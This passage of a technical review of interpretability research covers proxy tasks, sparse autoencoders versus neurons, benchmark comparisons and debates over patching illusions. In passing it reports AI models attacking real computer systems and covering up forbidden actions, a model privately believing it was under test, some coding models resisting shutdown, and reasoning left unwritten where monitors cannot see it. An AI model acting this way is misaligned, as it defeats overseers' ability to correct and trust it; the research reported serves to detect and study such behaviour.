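Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. As of 3 December 2026, it gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also looking for ways to describe a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

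One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Another is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This qualifies DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but it will be less useful for a model that leaves more of its reasoning unwritten.

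The team still does basic research on model cognition and generalisation and studies activations directly, but a complete breakdown into components is no longer its main goal.

An earlier Anthropic project suggests what a description at another level might look like. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

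Such a description can be useful without identifying any attention heads. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the whole approach, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description, and that the model writing it may make things up. Checking the findings by other means answers the second objection, though only for the cases checked, and does not answer the first.

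The two companies' researchers differ over when to introduce a task. DeepMind's team tries to find one within about two weeks of starting to explore. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful before then. Researchers on one project that Lindsey supervised started with the question "What is the Assistant?" and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction associated with the model's usual persona. They asked only afterwards whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to jailbreak.

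A reader of Google DeepMind's post made this point more strongly, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. DeepMind accepts that some researchers should work this way but thinks too many already do.

### Whether success on a proxy task carries over

The pragmatic view has more trouble with transfer, because a method can succeed on a proxy task without anyone knowing when it will fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues mention a common case in which a probe predicts a behaviour accurately, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change it.

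The probe may be detecting something that has no effect on the behaviour, like rudeness in the earlier refusal example. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Both are 2 on every harmful prompt in the data and 0 on every harmless one, and the model refuses whenever $x$ is greater than 1. A probe that uses only $y$ classifies every prompt correctly. But if a researcher adds 2 to $y$ on a harmless prompt, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful and the model still answers, because its refusals depend on $x$.

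A pragmatist can reply that the probe was built to detect harm, and does, and that anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour should choose a direction by testing whether it does so. This is a fair answer about steering, but the probe may also fail at detection. If a new jailbreak leaves $x$ at 2 and lowers $y$ to 0, the probe will miss it, and no one could have predicted this from the probe's perfect score.

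Knowing more about the mechanism could help here. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is titled "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior". In the example, $x$ has a downstream connection to refusal and $y$ does not, so a researcher who traced the connections would know which number to change before trying either.

Google DeepMind raises much the same problem. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways in which success on a proxy task might not reflect progress towards the goal, to test on different data, as in the SAE study's tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and to replace the task if it stops tracking the goal. The team also argues that current frontier models, though different from future ones, are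 better stand-ins for them than GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not generalise.

Joshi and colleagues present causal inference as a complement to proxy tasks that could specify when success on those tasks should carry over to new settings. They acknowledge that its guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold once a model is in use, so both approaches still require testing in new settings.

In the shutdown experiment, clarifying the prompt worked every time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarification. Google DeepMind speculates that models specialised for coding may treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, but it could not investigate further because OpenAI has not released those models' internals.

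## Which component to analyse: neurons, directions or learned features

Google DeepMind's researchers stopped relying on SAEs because of their results, but those results don't show which component others should analyse instead. A linear probe can detect harmful prompts without any account of the network's parts, but explaining how a network reaches an answer requires dividing it into components. The usual candidates are single neurons, directions learned for a particular hypothesis (as in DAS) and SAE features. Most researchers gave up on neurons several years ago, though in late 2026 several groups argued that the reasons for doing so were bad.

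### Why researchers left neurons

A neuron is easy to interpret if it responds to only one concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else. Changing this neuron's activation moves the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

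Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. According to Cammarata, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023 on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

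Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the explanation that much of the field adopted. *Superposition* occurs, in the definition used by *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, when a network linearly represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Suppose that a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

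$$v_A = (1,\,0), \qquad v_B = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad v_C = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

If only A is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present at strength 1, their dot products are only 0.5 each, so the arrangement works best when features rarely occur together. The first neuron rises for A and falls for B and C, while the second rises for B and falls for C. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, although the two together distinguish all three.

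A larger space has room for many more features. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the dot product of two random unit vectors in it is typically about 0.04, so thousands of features could share the space with little interference between any two.

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. In the AND network that Geiger and colleagues used to introduce DAS, the first layer rotates the two inputs, so each hidden unit responds to both. The two features are not in superposition, because the hidden layer has two dimensions, and undoing the rotation separates them.

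Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list further reasons why researchers gave up on neurons. Automated descriptions of neurons often fitted poorly and changed with the data set. Representations also seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

### What SAE features assume

Researchers designed SAEs to undo superposition, so an SAE usually has more features than the activation has dimensions. It rewrites the activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, which can recover the network's own concepts only if they have this form, and some may not. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a cycle, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates to describe.

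Leask and colleagues tested the more ambitious hope that a large enough SAE would find *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones).

Leask and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature that made the smaller SAE reconstruct activations more accurately supplied information it had lacked, while a feature that made the reconstruction worse duplicated information it already had. They compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. At each of the four steps from 768 to 12,288 features, the larger SAE contributed new features that improved the reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

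Testing every combination of features would have taken too much compute. The researchers therefore classified a feature in the larger SAE as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, they used a cut-off of 0.4. They picked both cut-offs after exploring the data, so the share of features that count as missing from the smaller SAE depends partly on that choice, but the existence of missing features does not.

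The features that were not new had often split. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE had three features in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

An SAE can also learn a single feature for a combination of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, whereas a large one might learn nine, one for each combination, because of the penalty that keeps SAE features sparse. If blue lies along (1, 0) and square along (0, 1), a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). Separate blue and square features reconstruct it perfectly with a strength of 1 each, so the penalty is 2 if it is the sum of the strengths. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal also reconstructs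 it perfectly, but with a strength, and therefore a penalty, of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, although it represents nothing beyond blue and square.

Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

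The size of the SAE affects the results of intervention experiments. Ablating "blue" in the six-feature SAE affects both blue circles and blue squares, while ablating "blue square" in the nine-feature SAE affects only blue squares. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a network has a general representation of blue only because they used SAEs of different sizes. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. This is good advice for someone who wants a useful tool, but following it means no longer assuming that SAE features are the units the model computes with.

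SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit of SAE features needs SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

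### Hidden units and output dimensions

Some of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from using the wrong baseline. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work compared learned features with an MLP's outputs instead of its hidden units, which are more numerous (3,072 versus 768 in GPT-2 small).

Hidden units differ from output numbers in more than size. The network applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages features to align with single units during training. It doesn't do this to the output numbers, so rotating them and adjusting the weights applied to them to match would not change what the network computes.

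Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for instance, or "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They estimated the importance of each unit $v$ as

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is the same sentence with the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse, and $m$ is the logit difference between the two verb forms. The score approximates how much the metric would move if the unit took its value from the other sentence. They kept the highest-scoring units and mean-ablated the rest.

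Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features until Arora and colleagues changed how they computed the gradient. The older method averages gradients at ten steps between the two sentences, which can be noisy. The newer method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation that gives the same result on that input, then computes a single gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them nearly abolished the behaviour.

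So the earlier conclusion against neurons depended on two methodological choices unrelated to whether neurons have clear meanings. The new result is also limited, because the ablated neurons kept their average values, which supply much of what the test sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore only had to carry the information that distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one.

### What counts as one job

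Cammarata claims much more broadly that networks can be understood through their own parts and that researchers never needed to untangle them. Several separate claims are easy to confuse here. A network could use few neurons on each token even if no one can say what those neurons do. A short description could predict when a neuron is active even if the neuron hardly affects the output. People can also disagree about whether a neuron has one function or several, depending on how they count.

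Most recent language models use a gated MLP, in which a neuron computes its activation $a$ from two products with the incoming vector $x$ and then adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, which closes the gate, and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The second product can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two *poles* and counts them separately.

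In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with one main job would be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still have two different jobs, one for each pole.

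Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far down into weak activations the count goes and on what the auditor regards as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about voyages in general and steam engines of the period. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that "boat" comes next. The analysis tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

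The essay also offers an explanation for apparent polysemanticity, which Cammarata calls *recursive generalisation*. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's history shows that each step was small and sensible, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that training had put unrelated things together because they did not interfere, as superposition predicts.

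That explains well how the neuron came about, but it doesn't make the neuron easier to use. A monitor that used the neuron to detect "do it yourself" would also respond to "iy", and ablating it to remove one function would damage the other. For an intervention, what the neuron responds to and affects now matters more than whether there is a reasonable account of how its functions are connected.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from image models. The last layer of InceptionV1, the model in which researchers first studied polysemantic neurons closely, had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as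 cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated features, the smaller versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures, but they did not. The same may not hold for language models, for which Cammarata has only the audits as evidence.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, count a neuron's functions by looking at what it adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function judged by its output, even though the inputs that activate it are unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

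By their count, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This standard is easier to meet than Cammarata's because it only rules out unrelated concepts contributed at the same time. A neuron that adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would pass, since it cannot be at both poles on the same token.

The count also depends on the tool used to translate a neuron's output into words. Shone and Dunlap used the *J-lens*, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the gradients at some of those positions are very noisy and corrupt the average, and described a version of the J-lens that mostly discards them.

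Which count is better depends on the use. A neuron that adds "John" in two settings is a reasonable tool for making a model say "John", but a poor detector of talk about hacking. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports results that fit this. Neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

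### Descriptions and causal effects

A written description of a neuron is most useful if it can predict something. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to study and describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

| Test | What the description has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
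| Prediction | Let a second model judge whether the neuron is active somewhere in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predict strong activations token by token, well enough to stand in for the neuron | 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron undone |
| Writing | Guide a model to write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than on any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

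The prediction test is the weakest of these. Text that activates a Colorado neuron differs so clearly from random text that even a vague description, such as "places in the western United States", might score well. Telling texts about Colorado from texts about Utah would be a harder test. Descriptions can also score well on networks with random weights, so a high score alone does not show that a neuron's behaviour was learned.

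Simulation is better evidence because it tests a causal effect. Ablating the neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the test measures how much of that harm is undone by using the simulated activations instead. If the model did not use what the description describes, ablation would cause no harm to undo.

Tigges and colleagues also studied neurons by their connections. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected, and then grouped activations with similar connections into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more causal effect than the others. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for "Tornado". With this method, researchers don't have to judge whether two texts are about the same thing, but they still have to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count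 as the same mode.

These descriptions did much better than those Huang and colleagues tested in GPT-2 XL, though the studies used different models and ways of writing descriptions. Tigges and colleagues also restrict their main claims to strong activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They report that the model depends most on these activations and that descriptions are most precise for them. Descriptions that fail on weak activations could therefore still cover most of what a neuron contributes.

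A neuron can have a clear description and a causal effect without being necessary for anything in particular. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so they consider facts distributed but still readable. Ablating a single neuron can therefore be as misleading as ablating the Name Movers was in the IOI task.

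### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues tested sparsity separately. Their model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A further shared expert is always on. In the experts the router picked, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of 4,096 neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%.

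Both numbers depend on choices. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the experiment kept all of the shared expert's neurons, which are also active. Counting them raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that the shared expert's weak ones could be removed too, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%.

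inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts and the other 17 were *dense*, meaning that they use every neuron on every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed went up.

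| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of components matters more than the share to anyone who wants to read a whole computation, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, however good each description is. The share may matter more for an automated search that starts by discarding most of the network.

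The 2.9% budget may also be stricter for larger models. It allows a rise of 0.116 if a model's loss is 4, but only 0.058 if it is 2, and a better model's last improvements are harder to achieve. Bushnaq similarly notes that, for SAEs, going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Some of the growth in the table might therefore come from the stricter budget, though a 20-fold increase is a lot to explain this way.

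A network can need more than 100,000 neurons on every token and still have a small circuit for one task, so these results are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. Predicting the next token of ordinary text draws on all the information a model has about the passage, whereas the agreement task requires only one distinction. The ablations also differ, since setting a neuron to zero removes its usual contribution and setting it to its average preserves it.

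inneratom-ai also questions how selective the neurons inside experts really are. A neuron in an expert is active only on the tokens that the router sends there, so the router may already have done much of the sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

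The title *LLMs are not already clean* goes further than these measurements support, because they measure sparsity, while Cammarata's 90% figure is about the jobs neurons do. The count would be the same if each of the 286,000 neurons had exactly one job. inneratom-ai says a labelling study to test the 90% figure is still to come.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Neurons might have clear functions even if superposition is common elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models close to full capacity. Superposition would be unnecessary anywhere in a network larger than its training requires.

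One reason is that the residual stream is much more crowded than an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, the attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons across 12 layers all write to a stream with only 768 dimensions. A single MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the number of dimensions in the stream it reads from.

Another argument against superposition in the neurons concerns noise. If two random directions in the residual stream have a typical dot product of 0.04, and 100 other features are active at equal strength, their combined interference is typically about 0.4 of the strength of the feature being read, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of active features. A layer that reads the feature can use its nonlinear function to suppress this noise. If the neurons were in superposition too, there would be no intermediate stage free of interference, and Linsefors doubts that any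 form of error correction would be worth the resources it would need. Linsefors also cites results from a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into subcomponents. The MLPs had fewer active subcomponents than neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

Only the last of these is a measurement, and it depends on that method dividing the weights correctly. The rest is an argument about what training would favour. If the argument is right, the best component depends on the part of the network. A researcher could study an MLP neuron by neuron but would still need directions or learned features for the residual stream. The argument also doesn't cover attention heads, which the usual account of IOI mainly relies on.

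### The MIB comparison

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of component on the same tasks. The benchmark starts from a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, such as whether to carry a one in addition. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and replaces the value of the component thought to hold the carry variable with its value from a run on 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the component holds that variable and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

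In most of the tasks, Mueller and colleagues looked for such variables in the residual stream. They used DAS to learn new directions for each variable from the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. For the ready-made components, they trained a *mask* on the same predictions to select the SAE features, or the single numbers of the residual stream, that work best together. As a baseline, they also patched the whole vector. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

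| Variable | DAS directions | Single numbers, with mask | SAE features, with mask | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, simple questions | 77% (91%) | 66% (73%) | 58% (65%) | 46% (68%) |
| Position of the right option, science questions | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 55% (67%) | 47% (72%) |
| Whether to carry a one | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |
| Continent of a city | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 64% (72%) | 53% (62%) |
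| Country of a city | 58% (64%) | 53% (59%) | 50% (57%) | 47% (53%) |

DAS scores highest throughout, as expected, because it is the only method that builds its directions from the correct answers. The whole vector does badly because it carries other variables along with the intended one, although a learned direction can also outperform it for less desirable reasons. More surprisingly, SAE features do no better than the untransformed numbers, and in this table they do worse.

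Mueller and colleagues summarise this as SAE features being no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" to mean a single dimension of any hidden vector. In the residual stream, these dimensions have no special status, and they are not the MLP hidden units that Arora, Cammarata and the others defend. The benchmark is therefore evidence against SAEs, but it isn't evidence for MLP neurons. It also doesn't show that single dimensions of the residual stream have meanings, because the mask can select many of them and the score is for the whole selection.

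The benchmark's scores measure how well a component fits a variable that researchers have already proposed. They don't measure how well a method discovers new variables, which is the purpose for which Google DeepMind kept its SAEs. The benchmark also can't always show whether a low score is due to the component or the hypothesis. On the carry task, no method scored better than chance on Gemma 2 2B, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable.

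The IOI task shows that analysing a finer component can improve on the results from a coarser one without overturning them. Wang and colleagues had found that the four S-Inhibition heads carry both the identity and the position of the repeated name. When Mueller and colleagues divided these signals between whole heads, the best division assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity to head 8.10. Directions within the heads' outputs separated the signals better, reducing the average squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity.

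Other methods have since done better than the original baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that transform activations nonlinearly brought substantial improvements in a competition that used the benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into regions and gives each its own local directions. The method learns these without using the hypothesis, then selects among them with a mask, as the benchmark does for SAE features. It beat the other methods that learn without a hypothesis, and outperformed DAS at isolating a city's continent. Some of the SAEs' shortfall may therefore come from the assumption that one fixed set of directions suits every input, rather than from learning components before having a hypothesis.

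## Whether a patched model still runs its own mechanism

DAS scored highest in the MIB comparison, but it learns a direction by adjusting it until the patched model gives the predicted answer. This procedure does not require the model to reach the answer in its usual way. Satchel Grant and colleagues point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that intervention experiments assume the model could have reached the patched state by itself. If it could not, the answer may come through a *hidden pathway*, a route through the network that a perturbation can activate but ordinary inputs never do.

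Adding random noise to a prompt's embeddings clearly risks putting the model in a state it wouldn't reach naturally, but a patch between two ordinary prompts can do this too. Suppose two numbers describe a state and the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. Patching the whole state avoids it at the patched location, because another run produced that state, but the rest of the run still comes from a different prompt.

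### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues show how a hidden pathway can imitate a real one in a network that simply copies its input:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output with a weight of 2 but is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

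Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Its dot product with the hidden state is $5/\sqrt{2}$ in the run on 5 and $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the run on 1. The patch adds the difference between these dot products times $v$, which is (2, 2, 0), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch needs both units to change the output, because the first supplies the difference between the two runs and the second turns that difference into an effect on the output.

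The same thing happens with any other pair of inputs. Patching from $x'$ into $x$ gives the hidden state $\big(\tfrac{x+x'}{2}, \tfrac{x'-x}{2}, x\big)$ and the output $x'$, which is also the output from patching the third unit. A researcher who looked only at outputs could not tell the two directions apart, and a search that rewards the right output would score them equally.

### The same effect in GPT-2

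In GPT-2 small, the MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little to indirect object identification (IOI). Its 3,072 hidden units feed only 768 outputs, so its hidden activation can change within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting anything downstream.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in that MLP's hidden units, and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the repeated name has the higher logit. The figures in brackets in the table show how often the patched model predicted the repeated name.

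| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| The whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that cannot influence the output, just as the toy network's direction depends on its disconnected unit. Patching the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of this direction that does not affect the three Name Movers' queries.

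They also found that, across ordinary prompts, the disconnected part of the MLP direction separates the two name orders much better than the connected part, which is therefore close to dormant. The patch turns the weak signal about name order that the MLP writes to the residual stream into a strong one.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts used different names, objects, places and templates from the training prompts. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even larger effect. So a successful patch in this location is not evidence that the MLP has learned anything about names.

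They found a stronger effect in factual recall. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model stopped doing this when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

This may explain why, as other researchers found, Meng and colleagues' method for editing a fact works even in layers that don't seem to store it. The method makes a small change to one MLP's output weights. For layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits with a change along one direction of the MLP's activation. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits failed almost completely. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can acceptably use a dormant route, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

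Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Two components often communicate through the residual stream with an MLP between them. The MLP reads from the stream, so some direction in its hidden units will usually vary with the signal. It also writes to the stream, so some other direction will be able to reproduce the signal. Combining these two directions is enough to produce one of the kind described.

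### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how a network represents information, which an interpretability method should be able to discover.

In an ordinary run of the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0) contributes $x$ to the output and the direction (1, −1, 0) contributes $-x$. The two cancel, so we could describe the network as computing $x - x + x$, with two copies of the input that each reach the output. Patching along one direction breaks the cancellation and reveals a copy that was already there.

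Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible and that they have no definition of a true explanation. They think it is unlikely to hold for real models, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many MLPs. The result with random weights supports their view. If a direction exists regardless of what the MLP has learned, finding it reveals little about what the MLP has learned.

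Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it rejects the toy network's third unit. Changes along (0, −0.4, 0.8) do not affect the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing this part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

That figure depends on using the vector at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length returns the output to 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit keeps. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in the toy network, though not for quite the reason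 they give. The test is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs, where the MLP direction and the residual-stream direction gave very different results.

Their other criticisms concern the evidence. The MLP patch made GPT-2 small predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in logit difference can look impressive when nothing has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%. But on these prompts GPT-2 small starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one MLP, although a researcher who judged DAS by how often the answer flipped would not have been misled.

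The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions might do that. The experiment shows that a patch can change an answer without the MLP having stored the fact, but researchers shouldn't train and test DAS on the same single pair.

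Much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch is supposed to show. A patch that works through a dormant route does show that changing this direction changes the answer, because the dormant route is part of the network. But it is poor evidence that GPT-2 small uses this direction to keep track of names.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

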